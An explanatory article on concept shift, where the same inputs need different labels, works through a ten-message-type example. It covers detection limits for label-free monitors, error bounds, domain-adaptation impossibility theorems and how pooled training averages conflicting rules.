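# Concept shift with identical input distributions: when the same inputs need different labels

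## What does it mean for tasks to share inputs but differ in labels?

Concept shift is a difference in which labels are correct for the same inputs. It can occur between two tasks, as when two support teams receive the same mix of mail but want different messages flagged, or between two periods of one task, as when a team changes its policy. Because the mail doesn't indicate which team's labels apply, a program that serves both teams without information about which one it is working for must be wrong for at least one of them on every message they disagree about.

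In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with their answers. Classical theory assumes that the training examples and later cases come from the same population, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) calls "an ideal situation rarely met in practice". Often the inputs change, as when a program trained on photographs is later given cartoons. A change in the answers alone, where the same inputs need different labels, is a harder problem.

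### Inputs, labels and tasks

An input x is the information the learner receives about a case, such as the text of a message, a photograph, or a patient's cholesterol level. Statisticians call inputs "covariates" or "features". A label y is the answer for that input, such as "flag" or "don't flag". The input distribution P(X), also called the marginal distribution of inputs, gives the probability of each input. The labelling rule P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label given the input. If every input has exactly one correct label, the rule reduces to a function c(x).

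A task is an input distribution together with a labelling rule. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, the probability of meeting a particular input with a particular label:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines a "domain" equivalently, as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels and a probability distribution over input-label pairs.

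A model, h, is a function that assigns a label to every input. Training means choosing, from some class of allowed functions, one that makes few mistakes on the labelled examples at hand. What matters afterwards is the error rate, the probability that the model gets a fresh case wrong:

err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

The probability here is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so an error rate depends on both the model and the task. The same model can have a very low error rate on one task and a very high one on another.

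Suppose three teams receive the same messages, which come in ten equally frequent types. Team A wants types 1 to 5 flagged, team B wants types 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and team R wants types 6 to 10.

| Message type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag | – | – | – | – | – |
| Team B | flag | flag | flag | – | – | flag | flag | – | – | – |
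| Team R | – | – | – | – | – | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |

The disagreement rate between two labelling rules, δ, is the probability that they give different labels to an input from the shared input distribution: δ = P(c₁(X) ≠ c₂(X)). Teams A and B disagree on four of the ten types (4, 5, 6 and 7), so δ = 0.4. Teams A and R disagree on every type, so δ = 1. With only two labels, this is a full reversal, in which the right label for one team is always the wrong one for the other. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the animals in the pictures stay the same.

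A model that has learnt team A's rule perfectly has an error rate of 0 on A's task, 0.4 on B's and 1 on R's, where random guessing would give 0.5. The model and the mail are the same in all three cases. Each team also flags exactly half of its mail, so counting flags without checking which messages carried them would not reveal any difference between the teams.

### Where a shift can sit

Two tasks differ whenever their joint distributions differ, and since the joint distribution is P(X) · P(Y|X), either factor can differ. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but the labelling rule P(Y|X) does not. For example, a product launch might raise type 1 to 60% of the mail while team A still flags types 1 to 5. In concept shift, the labelling rule changes. Switching from team A to team B while the mail stays the same involves only concept shift.

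Label shift is defined by factoring the joint distribution the other way, as P(Y) · P(X|Y), where P(Y) is how common each label is and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs with that label look like. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The usual example is an illness that becomes rarer while the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.

These categories can overlap. Suppose flagged messages drop from half of team A's mail to a tenth, with the mix inside each group unchanged. Types 1 to 5 now make up 2% of the mail each, and types 6 to 10 make up 18% each. This is label shift by definition, but it is also covariate shift, because the input distribution has changed and A's rule has not. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) noticed this overlap in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* and removed it by counting a case as covariate shift only if P(X|Y) also changes.

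A change in P(Y|X) does not by itself prove that someone has adopted a new labeling rule, because label shift can also cause it. Suppose a certain cholesterol level occurs in 30% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half of all patients are ill, a patient at that level is ill with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. If only a tenth are ill, the probability is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.25, even though the definition of "ill" is the same.

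Fixing the input distribution, P(X), rules out covariate shift by definition. It also rules out label shift, because P(X) is a mixture of the input distributions for each label, and changing the label proportions changes the mixture. The exception is when the inputs are distributed identically under both labels, but then, as González and colleagues point out, a classifier cannot use the inputs to tell the labels apart. Any difference between two tasks with the same input distribution must therefore be in P(Y|X).

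Along with the rule, the mix of inputs within each class changes. Type 4 makes up one in five of the messages that team A flags and none of those that team B flags. In González and colleagues' scheme, concept shift also changes P(Y), the overall share of each label. This is common but not necessary. In the example with ten message types, B drops two types that A flags and adds two that A ignores, so the overall share of flagged messages stays the same.

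### One thing, several names

The terminology has long been a mess. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that authors use different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts. Their attempt to standardize the terms did not fully succeed. Eleven years later, González and colleagues listed seven other names in use for what they call prior probability shift, including "label shift".

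The name "label shift" causes the most confusion. In most of machine learning it means, as above, that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. In natural language processing it can mean that P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, and remark that others call this concept shift. A reader who takes a theorem about label shift from one literature to the other will therefore apply it where its assumptions fail.

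Some other terms mean the same thing as "concept shift", or nearly so. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) uses "real concept drift", where "real" only distinguishes this type of drift from others. "Drift" tends to suggest change over time and "shift" a difference between two datasets, though many authors use them interchangeably. "Posterior drift", a term from statistics, comes from calling P(Y|X) the posterior.

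Authors also disagree about whether P(X) has to stay fixed. Kouw and Loog, and Lemberger and Panico, define concept shift as a change in the labelling rule while the input distribution stays the same. Gama and colleagues say only that the input distribution "may stay unchanged". Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, holds that concept drift usually brings covariate shift with it. González and colleagues accept that inputs and rule can change together, as when the cause of a disease mutates and produces new symptoms. They exclude such cases from their study because, they argue, the problem becomes essentially unlearnable when nothing is held constant. Hupkes and colleagues use a separate name, "full shift", for a change in both.

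The loose usage probably describes working systems better, because the mail and the policy tend to change in the same month. The strict usage isolates the labelling rule, and from here on "concept shift" means that P(Y|X) differs while P(X) stays the same, with any exceptions marked.

### Cases outside the textbook

Hupkes and colleagues give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The correct sentiment label changes, though the two sets of reviews do not strictly share an input distribution, since mascara reviews contain many words that software reviews lack. The example is a pure concept shift only for a learner that receives just the phrase as input. Hupkes and colleagues also mention a cleaner case, in which the inputs can match exactly because the same sentences are labelled for two tasks. A sentence can be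 labelled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity.

Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, whose names vary by region. This is concept shift if the input is the drink and the label is its name, because the same drink then needs different labels in different regions. If the name is instead part of a text that the learner reads, the inputs themselves vary. That may be why lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania classify "soda vs. pop" as dialect and slang, separately from concept shift.

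People can also decide to change a label's definition, so the same input can get a different label. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Kouw and Loog describe a prognosis for flu patients in which the classes were at first "remission" and "complications", but further outcomes later came to count as complications too.

Perhaps the purest example is Gama and colleagues' reader of online news. The distribution of incoming articles often stays the same while the reader's interests change, so the same story can be interesting one day and uninteresting the next.

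González and colleagues turn the five-star ratings of Amazon reviews into two labels by choosing a cut point. Of the 7.8 million book reviews in their table, 9.4% have three stars. Moving the cut from just below three stars to just above changes those reviews from positive to negative. The texts stay the same, so the two rules share an input distribution and δ = 0.094. Because every changed label goes from positive to negative, the share of positive reviews falls by the same amount, from 83.6% to 74.2%, and anyone tracking that share would notice. The same check would not detect the disagreement between teams A and B, although it is four times as large.

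### A second rule, a slip, or an open question

Two other things produce conflicting labels for the same input, and neither involves a second labelling rule.

One is label noise, meaning random errors around a single rule. Suppose team A's clerk hits the wrong key one time in ten, whatever the message. Type 4 is then flagged in about 90 cases out of 100, and with enough examples the majority label matches A's rule. Team B never flags type 4, however many examples are collected. A model that follows A's rule is wrong on 10% of messages when scored against the clerk's labels, with the errors spread evenly over all ten types. Scored against B's labels, it is wrong on 40% of messages, which is every message in types 4 to 7. An annotator who always mislabels type 4 is in effect applying another rule, so consistent errors belong with B's case even if people call them noise.

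The formula does not distinguish a change in the intended labels from a change in how often the clerk makes mistakes. If the clerk gets tired and makes a mistake one time in five, P(flag | type 4) goes from 0.9 to 0.8. This is concept shift by definition, because P(Y|X) has changed, although team A wants the same labels as before. The disagreement rate avoids this problem because it compares only the functions c(x), which don't include the clerk's mistakes.

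The other source of conflict is an ambiguous input, which doesn't determine the label even when every record is accurate. In Kouw and Loog's example, healthy people and people who will develop heart disease overlap in their cholesterol levels, so any threshold misclassifies some of them. If 70% of the patients at a given level fall ill, the best prediction is "disease", which is wrong for the other 30%.

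The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Careful relabelling reduces noise, and a further measurement, such as age or blood pressure, may resolve an ambiguous case. Neither helps with teams A and B, whose labels are accurate and whose messages contain nothing more to measure. The learner needs to know which team's rule applies. It can be hard to distinguish these situations using the data alone. Lemberger and Panico identify the core difficulty in changing environments as separating a random outlier among the labels from a genuine change in the rule. When examples from several teams are pooled without recording which team labelled each one, they can look exactly like the work of a single careless team.

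## Can a learner tell the tasks apart from the inputs alone?

Suppose a program that has learnt team A's rule perfectly starts to receive unlabelled mail from a new client, who may follow team A's policy or team B's. If both kinds of client get the same mix of messages, the program cannot tell from the mail which policy applies, however much of it the program reads. The disagreement rate δ then sets a minimum on the program's mistakes across the two kinds of client.

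### Unlabelled inputs have the same statistics under both rules

Let x₁, …, xₙ be a sample of unlabelled inputs, and let T be any statistic, meaning any quantity computed from the sample. T could be the share of long messages, a model's average confidence, or the number of messages on which two models disagree. A trained model computes its output from x, so confidence and disagreement are also functions of the inputs, even though they may seem to carry information about the correct labels.

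The proof that T cannot separate the tasks has three steps.

1. Under either task, the inputs are independent draws from P(X), so the probability of a particular sample is P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(xₙ).
2. The probability that T falls in some range is the sum of these products over all the samples for which T falls in that range.
3. The labelling rule appears nowhere in this sum. If two tasks share P(X), T therefore has the same distribution under both.

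A label-free detector is a statistic with two values, "alarm" and "no alarm", so the probability of an alarm after a rule change equals the false-alarm rate. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will also detect 5% of rule changes, by chance. A larger sample doesn't help, because the three steps hold for every n.

In the example with ten message types, suppose the program uses A's rule and a detector raises an alarm if the program flags at least 15 of the next 20 messages. Each message has a 50% chance of being one of types 1 to 5, which the program flags, so the probability of an alarm is about 2%. This probability is the same whether the client follows A's policy, B's or R's, although the program is always right under A's policy and always wrong under R's. Now suppose the client keeps A's policy, but a product launch raises type 1 to 60% of the mail, with the other nine types sharing the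 rest equally. The probability of an alarm rises to about 73%, even though every answer is still correct.

A more general version of the result uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any detector,

P(alarm after the change) − P(alarm without the change) ≤ TV

where TV compares the distributions of the whole unlabelled sample before and after. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit in this form, while crediting the basic point to earlier work on drift. The words "whole sample" matter. If A's mail arrives shuffled and B's arrives in long runs of a single type, each type can still make up a tenth of both, but a detector that counts repeats could separate them. The proof needs the sequence of inputs to have the same distribution under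 both tasks, and independent draws from the same P(X) guarantee that.

### Why the errors add up to at least δ

Wherever two labelling rules, c₁ and c₂, disagree, any model h is wrong for at least one task. Write [statement] for 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Then for every input,

[h(x) ≠ c₁(x)] + [h(x) ≠ c₂(x)] ≥ [c₁(x) ≠ c₂(x)]

Averaging over the shared input distribution turns each bracket into a probability:

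err₁(h) + err₂(h) ≥ δ

If the two tasks are equally likely, the expected error is half the left-hand side, so it is at least δ/2. The larger of the two errors is also at least δ/2.

With only two labels, the sum has an exact value. Every input on which the rules disagree contributes one error. An input on which they agree contributes none if the model is right and two if it is wrong, so the sum is δ plus twice the probability that the model is wrong where the rules agree. Here are four possible models for teams A and B, where δ = 0.4:

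| Types the model flags | Error on A | Error on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (A's rule) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 (B's rule) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The model that flags only types 1, 2 and 3 splits the unavoidable errors evenly between the teams. Flagging everything adds avoidable errors on types 8, 9 and 10, which neither team wants flagged. Teams A and R disagree on every type, so the sum is exactly 1 whatever the model does, and the average is 0.5.

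When the tasks are not equally likely, the expected error is at least δ times the smaller of their probabilities. If nine clients in ten follow A's policy, the minimum is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and a program reaches it by always using A's rule. This 4% average error falls entirely on the remaining clients, who get wrong answers on 40% of their messages.

### More labelled data from team A does not help

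The learner may also have a million labelled messages from team A. Call these L, and call the new client's unlabelled messages U. L comes from team A whatever policy the client has, and U has the same distribution under both policies, so the probability of L and U together is the same in both cases. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A against B after the data = odds before the data × 1

A learner that starts at 50:50 on whether the client uses A's rule is still at 50:50 after a million labels from A. The labels can establish what A's rule is beyond doubt, but not whether the client uses it. Knowing B's rule completely would not help either.

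The error bound therefore applies to every learning algorithm as well as to every fixed model. The model an algorithm produces may depend on the data, but the data have the same distribution in both tasks, so the algorithm is as likely to produce any given model on one task as on the other. Each model's errors on the two tasks sum to at least δ, so the algorithm's expected errors do too.

People still routinely reuse an old rule on new data, often with good results. A prior belief that policies rarely change, or that most clients resemble team A, justifies this. The unlabelled mail doesn't support that belief. One accurately labelled type 4 message from the client would settle the choice between A and B.

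### The impossibility theorems of 2010

Researchers had already studied what unlabelled data can do when the inputs change as well. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from a source task and unlabelled inputs from a target task, and must produce a model for the target. Earlier work had shown that the learner can succeed if both the source and target inputs are similar and the joint error λ is small, meaning that a single model in the allowed class does well on both tasks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked whether the popular covariate shift assumption, that the labelling rule is the same for both tasks, could replace either condition.

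A learner cannot tell the tasks apart from the inputs alone. "Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" first shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough for success on the target task if the inputs may differ. Its second theorem shows that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough if λ may be large. In both cases, for every learning algorithm and sample size, there is a labelling rule that meets the stated conditions and, with probability at least 1/2, gives the algorithm a target error of at least 1/2, which is about as bad as guessing.

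In the proof of the second theorem, the inputs lie on a line, with source inputs at the odd multiples of a small step and target inputs at the even multiples. All source inputs have the label 0. The allowed models are thresholds, which give the label 1 below some point and 0 from there on. Two thresholds disagree only on an interval, and any interval contains nearly the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs. The measure that Ben-David and colleagues use compares probabilities on these intervals, so the two sets of inputs are almost identical by that measure.

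No point occurs in both tasks, so the source labels don't constrain the target labels. The target points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, and covariate shift would hold either way. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its errors on the two candidate targets add up to 1. These candidates share an input distribution but have opposite labels, so the theorem depends on a full reversal, with δ = 1.

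The construction reflects a common situation. When the set of possible inputs is much larger than any sample, as with written messages, the two samples rarely share an input. Ben-David and colleagues point out that almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift.

They also give a pair of problems that shows how this affects reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target inputs and then trains as usual. In this version, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 from 0 to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again from 0.9 to 1. Target inputs lie only between 0.9 and 1, and the allowed models are again thresholds.

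- Without reweighting, the best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of source inputs. A threshold of 1 is wrong on 20%. The learner therefore chooses 0.7 and gives every target input the label 0.
- With reweighting, only the source examples between 0.9 and 1 count. These all have the label 1, so the learner gives every target input the label 1.

Reweighting reduces the target error from 1 to 0 if the correct target label is 1 throughout, but increases it from 0 to 1 if the correct label is 0 throughout. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both problems, so no analysis of them can show whether to reweight. Even though each problem has a threshold that does well on source and target together (1 in the first, 0.7 in the second), the learner cannot tell which one it needs.

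When two tasks share an input distribution, how well a model trained on one can do on the other depends on λ, the lowest total error that a single model can reach on the two tasks. Any model's errors on the two tasks sum to at least δ, the probability that their labels differ for the same input, so λ is at least δ. A learner without target labels cannot measure λ.

Some assumption about the shift therefore has to come from outside the data. Tasche (2026) states in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that, without any assumption about the type of shift, unlabelled target inputs can't be used to meaningfully predict the target labels, or even how common each label is. An assumption can also be too weak to help. Factorizable joint shift allows a covariate shift and a label shift one after the other, and Tasche notes that, without further constraints, the target inputs still don't determine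 which shift took place.

### An experiment with swapped labels

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested their label-free detector, CALD, on this problem in *When to Trust a PFN*. CALD is meant to warn users when a prior-fitted network, or PFN, is about to fail. A PFN is a model for tables of data that trains once on millions of artificial tables. It then takes a set of labelled rows as context and predicts labels for new rows without further training.

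CALD starts with some labelled rows from the old data, called "anchor" rows, and a batch of new unlabelled rows. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay right on the anchor rows while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict more when the new rows resemble the old ones, which keeps the loss on the anchor rows, a measure of prediction error, relatively high. The loss falls when the new rows are unfamiliar. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in nearly all of its trial runs on old data.

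Nguyen and colleagues measure detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed batch gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, while one whose scores have the same distribution with and without the change has an AUROC of 0.5.

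They created a full-strength concept shift by swapping the new batch's class labels according to a fixed scheme and leaving the input rows unchanged. For comparison, they created a label-prior shift (also called label shift) by resampling the batch so that some classes became more common. The table shows the AUROC for five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | No shift | Label-prior shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift (points) |
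|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52.2 |

Swapping the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points across the ten datasets. On nine of them, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. The accuracy losses are about what the error bound predicts. For example, Adult Income has two classes, so a model that is right on 82% of rows before a swap is right on 18% afterwards, a loss of 64 points.

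The exception is Covertype, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to their sampling procedure, which selected rows by class, so changing the classes also slightly changed the mix of inputs. UCI Heart has a high AUROC in every column because its supposedly unchanged rows already differed from the calibration data.

Label-prior shift barely affected accuracy, but CALD detected it with an AUROC of 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets because the shift changed P(X). CALD missed it on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the inputs of the classes overlap so heavily that even a large change in class proportions left P(X) almost the same. CALD also did not respond at all to a different shift that was disastrous for accuracy.

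Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure under concept shift as an instance of a lemma in their appendix, but that lemma measures how harmful a shift is, not whether anyone can detect it. It expresses the loss of accuracy as a weighted average over the cases the model gets wrong, where the weights depend on how much more common each combination of input and label has become. It also requires every new combination of input and label to have been possible before, which is false when each input has one correct label and the labels swap. The impossibility follows instead from the three-step proof above. CALD's labels all come from the old data, so for a fixed set of old data its score depends only on the new inputs.

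The experiment was small, with one network, one detector setting and two random seeds, but a larger one would have given the same result unless the inputs had changed. Sanderink pooled a model's estimates of its own errors over 10,000 photographs and got an AUROC of 0.955 when the pictures were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept shift did not change any monitored quantity at all. The 0.500 and the lack of change were inevitable, because a label-free detector receives the same inputs before and after an experimenter relabels them. Such tests are useful for checking whether information about the labels has leaked into the detector, as it did indirectly with Covertype.

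### Why label-free detectors still report successes

Outside such experiments, a change of rule often affects the inputs too, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that different types of drift can occur together. A detector that monitors only P(X) could then give useful warning of changes in P(Y|X), even though it cannot detect them directly.

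Inputs can still help a learner detect a rule change if they tend to move when the rule does. Suppose the rule changes in one month out of ten, and the inputs move in 80% of those months but in only 10% of the others. After a month in which the inputs moved, the probability that the rule changed is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. After a month in which they didn't, it is about 2%. This inference depends on the 80% and 10% figures, which have to come from past months in which someone checked the labels, or from knowledge of how the business works.

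Most label-free detectors assume some link between changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule, though the form of this assumption varies by detector. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) gives the general form, which is that the two changes often happen at the same time.

In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) tested two drift detectors on two wireless network applications. One application locates a device from radio signals, and the other finds faulty links. The detectors reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on the first and 0.80 to 1.00 on the second. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, and its maximum is 1.) In both applications the drift came from new classes, such as positions absent from the training data, which brought new signal patterns.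 These results therefore depend on new classes having new inputs.

Tziouvaras and colleagues describe their detectors as agnostic to the type of shift, but that cannot be right for concept shift with fixed inputs, which is on their list of types. One of the two detectors, CFPT, uses the deployed model to label the new data, keeps the labels with the highest confidence, and trains a second model on them. If team A's program did this for a client with team B's policy, all the new labels would follow A's rule, and the result would look the same as for a client with A's policy.

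Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, say more explicitly that without labels one can detect only drift that involves the inputs. Their method tests whether P(X) has changed. It splits the old and new data into batches, measures how far each batch is from the training data, and checks whether the new batches are systematically closer or further away. They evaluated it on simulated changes in the inputs, such as a small increase in the average of each of 100 features. These simulations measure how well the method finds changes in P(X), but they do not test whether such changes accompany a new labelling rule.

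CALD's success on natural shifts depends on harmful shifts bringing unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues counted the shifts in seven of their 14 datasets as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of these, the better of two versions of CALD raised the alarm at least 99% of the time. But inputs can also be unfamiliar when a shift is benign. On Bank Marketing, a natural shift lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, which counted as benign, yet both versions raised the alarm at least 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues list pure concept shift as outside the detector's scope.

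Some methods monitor the model's outputs instead of the raw inputs. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), a survey of learning on small devices, describes these as monitoring proxies for P(Y|X). They can reduce false alarms by ignoring input changes that don't affect the model's answers. But a fixed model's outputs depend only on x, so these methods cannot detect a pure change of rule any better than methods that monitor the inputs directly. *What Changed?* (2026) concludes that detectors that train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones also miss every pure concept change.

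The link between inputs and rules is least reliable when someone has a reason to break it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where attackers can change the pattern of fraud while keeping the overall distribution of transactions the same. Input monitoring would then give a bank no warning, even if the monitoring had worked for years because earlier changes in fraud also changed the transactions.

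## What happens when the tasks are mixed, and can they be separated again?

Suppose a company puts labelled messages from teams A and B into one file, without recording which team labelled which message, and trains a single model on it. Unlike unlabelled mail, this file contains information about both rules. The model averages the two rules or follows the majority, and recovering both rules usually requires knowing which messages came from the same team.

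### What one model learns from the pool

Let π be the share of the pool that comes from team A, and write 1 for "flag" and 0 for "don't flag". The proportion of flagged labels at an input x is then

q(x) = π · c₁(x) + (1 − π) · c₂(x)

where c₁ is A's rule and c₂ is B's. It is 1 where both teams flag, 0 where neither does, π where only A flags and 1 − π where only B does. What the model makes of these proportions depends on its loss function, which scores each prediction against its label.

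The squared loss for predicting g when the label is y is (y − g)². The average loss at x is π(c₁ − g)² + (1 − π)(c₂ − g)², and setting its derivative to zero gives g = q(x), the weighted mean of the two rules. In an equal pool, the model predicts 0.5 for type 4, and its loss is 0.25 whichever team sent the message.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −ln g when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − g) when it is 0. Its average is −q ln g − (1 − q) ln(1 − g), which is also lowest at g = q. The model therefore outputs probability q for label 1 and 1 − q for label 0. The same holds for more than two labels. In *Subjective Learning for Open-Ended Data*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a picture of a red sphere that some people label by colour and others by shape. A single model trained on these labels learns "50% red, 50% sphere".

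0-1 loss counts mistakes, so the best answer is whichever label is more common. If the shares are equal, the two answers tie.

| Message types | A's label | B's label | Predicted probability of "flag", 50% from A | Same, 70% from A | Majority answer, 70% from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | flag | flag | 1 | 1 | flag |
| 4, 5 | flag | – | 0.5 | 0.7 | flag |
| 6, 7 | – | flag | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
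| 8, 9, 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The lowest possible error on the pool is, as before, δ times the smaller share, or min(π, 1 − π) · δ. For teams A and B, this error floor is 0.2 with equal shares and 0.12 with a 70:30 split. With the 70:30 split, 88% accuracy on the pool can mean that the program has learnt only A's rule.

When outputs are numerical, averaging across tasks can give a prediction that is wrong for every task. In *Task Understanding from Confusing Multi-task Data*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2020) mixed points from two curves and fitted one network to them using squared loss. The network learnt a curve halfway between the two, with a loss of 0.642. With three curves the loss was 0.785. More training would not have helped, because a single function minimises squared loss by predicting the mean label for each input.

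### How opposite labels cancel during training

Logistic regression shows what happens inside the training process. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get w · x, and converts the sum into a probability p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss for one example, which is the direction in the weights that raises the loss fastest, is

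(p − y) · x

and training takes a small step the opposite way.

Training usually starts at or near zero weights, where p = 0.5 for every input. Suppose an input with features (1, 2) appears once with the label "flag" and once without it. The two gradients are (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1), which cancel, so the pair doesn't change the weights. If other examples have moved the weights to (0.4, 0.3), then w · x = 1 and p = 0.73. The gradients are now (−0.27, −0.54) and (0.73, 1.46), and their sum pushes the prediction back towards 0.5.

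If the whole pool consists of A's rule and its full reversal in equal shares, every input appears equally often with opposite labels, and the model stays at zero. With teams A and B, the model can still learn from the six undisputed types. If it has a separate weight for each type, it learns those six and keeps the other four at zero.

Some methods try to reduce this kind of conflict by editing the gradients. PCGrad, introduced in 2020, computes one gradient per task. When two of them, g₁ and g₂, point in partly opposite directions, it removes from g₁ the part that opposes g₂:

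g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂

PCGrad does the same for g₂ and adds the results. This can help when tasks have compatible answers but their gradients conflict on the shared weights. For two opposite labels on one input, the gradients lie on a single line, so removing the opposing part leaves nothing of either gradient. At weights (0.4, 0.3), a PCGrad step on the pair above is zero, so the model doesn't even return to 0.5.

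PCGrad also requires knowing which task each example belongs to, and the pooled file doesn't record that. Even when the tasks are known, its advantage is in doubt, because in comparisons published in 2022, properly tuned and regularised models trained on the sum of the task losses did about as well as those trained with PCGrad and similar methods. In any case, no way of combining gradients can bring a single model below the error floor.

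### Single examples look the same as noise

A learner could instead try to separate the pool and fit one model to each team. Whether this is possible depends on how the examples arrive.

Take an equal pool of team A and its reversal, team R, in which every message comes from one of the two at random, independently of the others. Writing c for A's rule, the probability of a flag is

½ · c(x) + ½ · (1 − c(x)) = ½

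for every input. The rule c has dropped out. Since the examples are independent, the probability of a whole file of n labelled messages is P(x₁) · … · P(xₙ) · (½)ⁿ, whatever c may be. A fair coin would produce the same file with the same probability. No algorithm can therefore recover A's rule from it, or even find out that there was a rule. With ten message types there are 1,024 possible rules, which form 512 pairs of a rule and its reversal, and all 512 pairs generate the same data.

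Unequal shares only partly change this. If 90% of the messages come from A and 10% from R, types 1 to 5 are flagged nine times in ten and the others one time in ten, so the majority label for each type gives A's rule. But team A's clerk would produce the same data by hitting the wrong key one time in ten, so the learner cannot tell whether the minority labels are mistakes or another team's correct answers.

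A learner can do better if it is told that the pool contains two error-free rules in unequal shares, because it can then work out both rules from the proportions. In the 70:30 pool of A and B, the flag rates are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Only the larger team flags the types at 0.7, and only the smaller team flags those at 0.3. As the shares approach equality, the two middle rates approach 0.5. With a 51:49 split, the learner would need about 10,000 examples of each disputed type before the standard error fell to half the distance between 0.51 and 0.5. At exactly 50:50, it can identify types 4, 5, 6 and 7 as disputed but not which of them the same team flags, so eight different pairs of rules fit equally well.

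The choice between these readings often comes from the method instead of the data. A well-known method for handling disagreement among annotators, developed by Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), estimates each expert's reliability and the hidden true label of each case together. This suits radiologists who are all looking for the same disease. The method would be wrong for teams A and B, because assuming a single true label for type 4 would count one team's accurate answers as mistakes.

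### What two examples from the same task reveal

Now suppose the file keeps messages in pairs, and both messages in a pair come from the same team, although the file doesn't say which team. A group like this is called an episode. It might be one annotator's work from one sitting, or the messages in a single upload.

The clerk and the mixture then look different. Here is how often each combination of labels occurs when both messages in a pair are of type 4:

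| Labels on the two messages | Team A's clerk, 10% slips | 90% from A, 10% from R |
|---|---|---|
| both flagged | 81% | 90% |
| one flagged | 18% | 0% |
| neither flagged | 1% | 10% |

Slips happen independently, so they often make the two labels differ. A change of team affects both labels together.

The same idea works for pairs of different inputs. Let d(x) = c₁(x) − c₂(x), which is 1 where only the first team flags, −1 where only the second does, and 0 where they agree. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. For two labels Y and Y′ from one episode, with inputs x and x′, it equals

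π(1 − π) · d(x) · d(x′)

because, once the inputs are fixed, only the choice of team can change the labels. If both inputs are disputed, the sign shows whether the same team flags both. If either is undisputed, the covariance is zero and the pair carries no information about how to group the rules. Independent slips at a rate ε shrink it by a factor of (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.64 for the clerk, but don't change its sign.

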